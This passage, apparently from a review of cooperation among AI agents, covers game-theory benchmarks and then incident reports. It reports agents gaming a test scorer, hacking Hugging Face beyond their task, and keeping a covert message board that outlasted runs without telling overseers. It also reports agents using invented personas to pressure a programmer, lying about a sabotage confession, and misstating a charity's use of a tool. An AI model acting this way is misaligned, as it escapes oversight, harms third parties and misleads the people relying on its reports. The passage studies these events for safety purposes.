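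$$x_k' = \frac{x_k\,e^{0.1 f_k}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{0.1 f_j}},$$

where f is the average payoff a model earns against the current population. A model that earns one point more than another therefore grows about 10.5% faster per step. As the shares change, so do the opponents a model is likely to meet, and with them its payoff.

Selection can favour cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as an example with a continuation probability of 0.8 shows. Two grim-trigger players earn 10 points each, and two constant defectors earn 5 each. When the two types meet, the defector earns 7 and the grim-trigger player 4. If each type makes up half the population, grim trigger averages 7 points and defection 6, so grim trigger spreads and its lead grows. In a single round, however, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so selection removes the little cooperation there was.

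The threshold for grim trigger applies here too. If fewer than a quarter of the players start with it, defectors earn more and take over. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of six models, most of which could already cooperate under these devices, so their result doesn't show that cooperation would spread from a few cooperators.

Selection also removed models that had done well by exploiting others. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B initially had one of the highest payoffs, while Claude averaged less than it would have earned if every model had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. As Qwen3-30B's opponents changed, its relative payoff fell, and other models largely replaced it.

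The size of the population matters too. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied six players with 40 units each who must together contribute 120 over ten rounds. If they fall short, a catastrophe destroys whatever they have kept with probability p. Everyone at a table faces the same risk, so for players i and j who contribute x_i and x_j, the difference in expected payoff is

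$$u_i-u_j = c\,(x_j-x_i),$$

where c is 1 if the group reaches the target and 1 − p if it doesn't. Unless catastrophe is certain, whoever contributes less always earns more than the others at that table.

When the whole population played as one group, selection therefore favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random between groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share. Low contributors still did better than the others in their group, but their groups missed the target more often. Tewolde and colleagues' calculation is closer to the large, mixed case, so it may be too optimistic for small groups that copy their most successful member.

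### Why more reputation information did not help

CoopEval's fuller version of reputation also showed agents whom their partner had played and what those players had done before. An agent needs this information to tell whether a partner defected to punish someone or to exploit them. Yet average cooperation was lower than with the simpler version, at 23% of the possible gain instead of 32%.

About two thirds of that difference comes from the trust game, where the score fell from 67% to 42%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the history and the chance of another round. Models did better with the fuller record in two of the five settings and worse in three. There is therefore stronger evidence that the extra information failed to help than that it did harm.

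The agents would have needed a shared rule for using reputation information. One such rule, the standing norm, treats defecting on a bad partner as acceptable, but nobody gave the agents this norm or a way to agree on one. They had to judge partners for themselves from a nested list of past encounters. Longer lists also gave them more to misread, and Tewolde and colleagues found that shorter histories tended to produce more cooperation under the reputation mechanism.

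In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except Gemini free-rode or undercut 50% to 100% of the time. Later partners could see these choices. When a partner had just defected, models defected against it 80% to 100% of the time. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

Extra information had helped in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. When they cut the record from three linked encounters to one, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's improvement disappeared. Each group of agents consisted of copies of one model and inherited strategies from earlier generations, which gave the agents a better chance of interpreting the record the same way. CoopEval's agents came from six different models and did not inherit strategies.

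### Does reasoning harm cooperation?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary ones. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected with or without reasoning when no mechanism made cooperation worthwhile. When there was such a mechanism, Gemini 3 Flash did about as well with reasoning as without it in most cases. The two studies used different generations of models and gave them different instructions.

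Models that answer directly, without reasoning first, may have changed since the earlier study. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even these models on text written by reasoning models, so they could have learned that defection is the dominant move without having to work it out.

The instructions matter because a model given no goal must choose its own. GPT-4o took part in both studies. It contributed 69% of its tokens when it had no stated goal and played repeatedly with the option of sanctions. In CoopEval, where it was told to maximise its own points in a single public goods game, it free-rode about 80% of the time. The games differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the goal, but Huynh and colleagues varied the goal directly.

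When the chance of catastrophe in the collective-risk game was set to zero, so that players could only lose money by contributing, four of the five models tested still contributed. Removing phrases such as "climate account" and the statement that the group "must" reach the target made no difference. Telling each player that only its own final cash mattered lowered contributions for most models. Much of what looks like cooperation in games without a stated goal may therefore come from models inferring what the user wants.

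Reasoning alone can still change how much a model cooperates. Bin Tareaf found that an instruction to think step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points, and a self-interested persona eliminated it. But listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered another model's cooperation by 58 points, so some of these small models react strongly to changes unrelated to incentives.

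Reasoning probably helps a model find the move that serves its goal. If that goal is its own payoff, better reasoning leads to more defection when nothing punishes defection, but to cooperation under a sound contract. Instructing models to be kind might also produce cooperation, but it depends on every user choosing to do so, and rival owners have little reason to trust each other to.

### Writing and using a contract

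For each possible move, a CoopEval contract set a whole number of points that a player making that move would receive from the others or pay to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is enough to give cooperators 1 point and charge defectors 1 point, so a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 points in total.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the bonus and the charge together need to exceed only 1 point, but in the trust game they have to exceed 10, because the second player gains that much by keeping the returns. Models had more trouble with the trust game. Most wrote a contract that made cooperation stable in only 50% to 67% of attempts, compared with 83% for Claude. In the public goods game, 94% of all proposed contracts made cooperating the best choice whatever the others did.

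A group needs only one good proposal if its members recognise it. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. Once they had accepted it, the best move was usually obvious.

Weaker models gained less from mediators and contracts. GPT-4o achieved 24% of the possible gain with mediators and 45% with contracts, while Gemini without reasoning achieved 85% and 114%. Gemini exceeded 100% with contracts because they also transferred points to it from other players. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating to the mediator as its best option but still chose at random, giving unpredictability as the reason.

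Contracts can even distract players who only need to coordinate. In CoopEval's stag hunt, where full cooperation earns 5 points, Qwen3-30B averaged 3.56 points without any device, 3.53 with contracts and 4.94 with repetition. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models, especially in games more complex than these.

### What perfect enforcement leaves out

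CoopEval's software recorded every move correctly, enforced every payment and made mediators follow their published rules. Players could not dispute what had happened or return under a new name. The contracts needed to cover only two to four labelled moves. By contrast, when one company's agent hires another's to write software, the parties first have to establish whether the work meets the agreement, and the agent that did the work may know more about its flaws than the customer does.

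Payments could also be as large as the players liked. One sample contract in the prompts gave a player 18 points for a move, far more than anyone could earn in the prisoner's dilemma. A real agent may not have enough money to pay that much. The public goods game in *When Transparency Backfires* includes this limit. A leader can fine the other members no more than they have left, so a member with an empty account can't be fined further.

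The leader in that game is also exempt from fines, so it could free-ride while forcing the others to contribute everything. A measure that covered only the members it can punish would then show full cooperation, so a measure of how well the rules work has to include the conduct of whoever enforces them.

Richer simulations have begun to test mechanisms with weaker enforcement. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a marketplace where, in one version, agents could pay to punish defectors or leave the punishment to others. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better among the market's 18 agents than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. Such a guarantee removes the chance to cheat, while sanctions and courts need someone to notice the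 offence and act on it.

The experiments in *Guardrails Between Agents* also favoured preventing violations over punishing them, in a simulated world where agents had 39 tools and could pursue open-ended activities for several game days. But prevention is possible only where the software controls the relevant action. A marketplace can hold a payment until the goods arrive, but it has no control over false statements that agents make to each other outside the market.

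## Observations and incident reports from real systems

The reports from 2026 describe agents that set up their own message boards, gave each other orders, signed their messages and gave up their own tasks for a group. Case reports like these can show that agents do something when nobody has designed a game to bring it out, but not how often they do it, because people mostly write reports about events that stand out. They also can't isolate the cause, since nobody has rerun the same events with one feature removed.

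### Agents at ordinary work

Most agents in companies hardly deal with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They found in mid-2026 that few organisations connected agents on purpose. Different employees' agents may interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Coding tools start worker agents for parts of a job, and a customer-service agent may pass a query to a specialist agent. The first agent usually passes on the entire original query and the two don't discuss it, so there is little to misunderstand.

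AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, runs the AI Village, where it deliberately puts agents together and leaves them to work on a shared goal. The agents have a group chat, email, shared documents and a virtual computer each. They spend one to three weeks on each goal, such as opening an online shop or reducing global poverty. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. It began with four agents working two hours a day and grew in a little over a year to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

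The agents write a great deal but read little of it. After every 40 actions, an agent summarizes what happened in its memory file, and the summary tends to include its conclusions but omit its doubts. The agents also write guides for newcomers, lists of lessons and histories of the Village, but they don't direct newcomers to the guides, and they relearn the same lessons. They can search the Village's whole history but seldom do, which limits how much the record of past conduct can help them judge partners.

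Chat made some of the agents' plans worse. When the organisers offered the agents a way to hire people for physical tasks, one agent suggested a scavenger hunt. The others praised each addition to the idea, and within five minutes they had turned it into a project with buried time capsules on several continents, environmental sensors and a data dashboard. The project failed because it had grown too large.

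The Village's most useful evidence concerns trust and comes from a project in which the agents built a game together. Each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a one had to act as a saboteur by sneaking a reference to an egg into the code. DeepSeek decided that the untidy spacing in GPT-5's code was a hidden egg message, and the group voted GPT-5 out, although the spacing contained no pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but the denial was so confident that others began to doubt the log, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised.

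A third agent, Claude Code, lost a vote after a technical failure. The next day an administrator confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them later recorded, despite the administrator's confirmation, that Claude Code had falsely claimed technical problems.

False records also reached the public. The charity Heifer International politely turned down a benefits checker that the agents had built. The agents stored the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

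Kozobarich picked these episodes because they were revealing, so they don't show how often the agents' records were right. But a controlled experiment described in the same article supports part of the explanation: agents that heard others present persuasive but false evidence later stored the false claims as memories.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents collaborated instead. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts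 and more than 70,000 messages and files.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared internal service that was not intended for messaging. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, and roughly 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

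Impossible tasks were a major reason the agents came together as a group. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. The agents that were stuck shared an interest in finding a general way to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

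Within hours the group had an answer that would have passed. The agents didn't use it because they believed the scorer would also read a record of how they had obtained it and reject them. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so much of the group's later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get around a check that didn't exist. In a similar episode in the Village, agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, then treated the administrators' correction as an attempt to deceive them.

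### Rules that the agents made for themselves

Agents on the board soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget of computing time sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

To protect shared files, the agents assigned each one an owner and introduced messages that meant "hold", "stop" and "veto". In one case a file disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to it. It looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in the same situation, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules failed at other times, as when one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for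 objections to a risky plan, and when another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

A veto could even stop an agent from doing something unethical. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through an account it had no right to use. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Yet both agents were themselves hacking, and many agents on the board went on to attack Hugging Face.

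On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. The agents responded with cryptographic signatures. An agent published a key with its name, and others could check that later messages came from the holder of that key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature proves that two messages have the same sender, but not who the sender is or whether it deserves trust. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

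### Agents that gave up their own task

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. Agents acting as recruiters therefore looked for volunteers, preferably ones with little computing time left. METR describes several of these cases but gives no total.

An agent called 53927 agreed to try something that might crash it. Its transcript ends after it announced the attempt, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to risk its task, then tried to put off doing so for two hours. A recruiter told it that its own score was already lost, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. It decided to go ahead, citing fairness, though METR did not confirm that it followed through. A third agent still had a very large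 budget and wondered whether to wait. After some urging, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

This last remark suggests that giving up a task needn't take much altruism. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing, and its experiment would raise the chance of each of n other agents by d. If it gives each of the others a weight w compared with itself, the experiment is worth its own task when

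$$w\,n\,d > p .$$

If 300 other agents each gain one percentage point, their total gain, nd, is 3. To volunteer, an agent with an even chance of passing would have to give each of the others about a sixth of the weight it gives itself. If its chance is 1%, a weight of one three-hundredth is enough. Many of the volunteers thought they had almost no chance because they expected the scorer to reject the answer they had already seen. The scorer would have accepted it, so they gave up a better chance of passing than they thought they had.

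Not every agent made the sacrifice. One agent invented a way to send the group information about the scorer after its own run ended, but removed its device minutes before finishing. It estimated the risk to its task at 10% or more and thought the group had little left to learn.

Each agent had its own score, so a purely self-interested agent would have used the group's discoveries and left the risks to others. METR noticed no free riding of this kind, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly. Of 100 agents METR examined that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 had mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 had mentioned helping their peers, with some agents giving more than one motive. These counts suggest that most agents expected to benefit from joining the attack, but they do not show why agents volunteered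 for risky experiments.

The counts are also rough because METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and could check only some of their work. METR warns that these copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so they may have made the agents seem kinder or better organised than they were.

### Separate test runs that found each other

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left them accounts and files to reuse, which later agents found and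 used.

Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5 (21% of its runs) and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its runs). These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left, and one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards, and it says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

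In both incidents, agents could cooperate without being active at the same time, because messages outlasted the runs that produced them. Removing the messages once didn't end the practice at OpenAI, where the board that agents had used in June disappeared on 6 July when the company replaced the service, and the agents had a new one two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) traces the practice to training in early May.

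### Did training teach the agents to defer?

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. The company believes that agents began improvising other ways to message each other by generalising from this training. Anderson reports that OpenAI also believes that training agents as subagents under an orchestrator made them defer to others. On this account, an agent that read an assignment on the board treated it much like an order from a legitimate coordinator.

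OpenAI searched its training records and found rare cases of agents using improvised channels even when the official tool was off. Training had reinforced this behaviour. In one of the runs that produced the main model, serious cases, such as agents passing on data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Some agents on the board also reasoned in terms of obedience. For example, KAM1196A wrote early on that it should "obey collective".

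But the overall rate of unauthorised messages in that training run stayed roughly flat. If practising teamwork simply made agents more willing to contact each other, that rate should have risen too. OpenAI also found that other kinds of cheating became more common during training, and that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board. Difficult tasks, a habit of cheating and long runs can explain why agents looked for help, but not why an agent would risk its own task because another agent asked.

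Anthropic's agents also coordinated in the AISI incident, so OpenAI's particular training can't be the whole cause. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, in which case such training could still explain the coordination, but this is unconfirmed. If Anthropic doesn't, agents may be learning to seek allies simply because allies help them get rewards, which Anderson would find more worrying.

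In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, suggests three possible explanations for the sacrifices. Models trained to be agreeable may give in to repeated pressure. Models may also have learned solidarity from the many stories about it in the human writing they were trained on. The third, training that rewards a group for its joint result, is close to OpenAI's explanation. The pressure on KAM1196A fits the first, but all three could have contributed.

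Anderson notes that the agents that reached the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been especially receptive to messages that justified it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This reasoning is closer to conformity than to obedience. An experiment could separate the two by training otherwise identical models with and without subagent practice, then showing each model either a direct request from a peer or only a report that peers had already acted.

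After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the earlier level. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the instructions and software the agents were given, whatever their training contributed.

### Identity, records and liability for deployed agents

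The reports show why it is hard to attach a reputation to an agent. In the AISI incident, one agent used several invented people to press a programmer to accept harmful code, and several agents used accounts that another agent had created. An account could therefore represent only part of one agent's activity, or the activity of several agents. The programmer refused the code after reviewing it, so the protection came from human review and not from knowing who had sent the code.

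Reid and colleagues sort the possible remedies by how much authority the agents' owners share. If one organisation runs every agent, it can set permissions, keep logs and shut agents down. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on rules through contracts or terms of use. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. The table separates what organisations already use from what they have proposed or are still developing.

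| | In use | Proposed or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ordinary accounts on platforms | Registries of agents |
| Records of conduct | Each company's own logs | Logs shared between organisations; reputation systems |
| Liability | Contracts and platform terms between organisations | An identifiable party answerable for every agent |
| Recourse | Reports to the platform and those affected; manual shutdown | Agreed triggers for escalation; tools to stop a whole class of agents |

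Existing measures are strongest inside a single company. OpenAI has extended automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring would have been needed because the agents didn't report one another. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

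Once agents act on someone else's platform, dealing with the harm depends on people contacting one another. AISI told GitHub what AISI's agents had done, and the two organisations worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached. Hugging Face shut out the agents that had broken into its systems and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. A registry linking each agent to a responsible organisation might have helped identify them sooner, but only if the agents had acted under their registered identities.

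A reputation system would also have to decide whose conduct it records. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's identity is transient and that dismissal or liability can't deter it. A bad record attached to a single run is useless once the run ends. A record attached to the model would warn others about a flaw that every copy may share, but it would also count against well-behaved copies working under better instructions. A record attached to the organisation that deployed the agent would affect a party that can pay damages and change how the agent works, which is why Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for every agent. Such a party is harder to establish for agents that individuals run at home. These agents are starting to appear as customers of companies' automated services, and their owners can deploy them without anyone else's approval.
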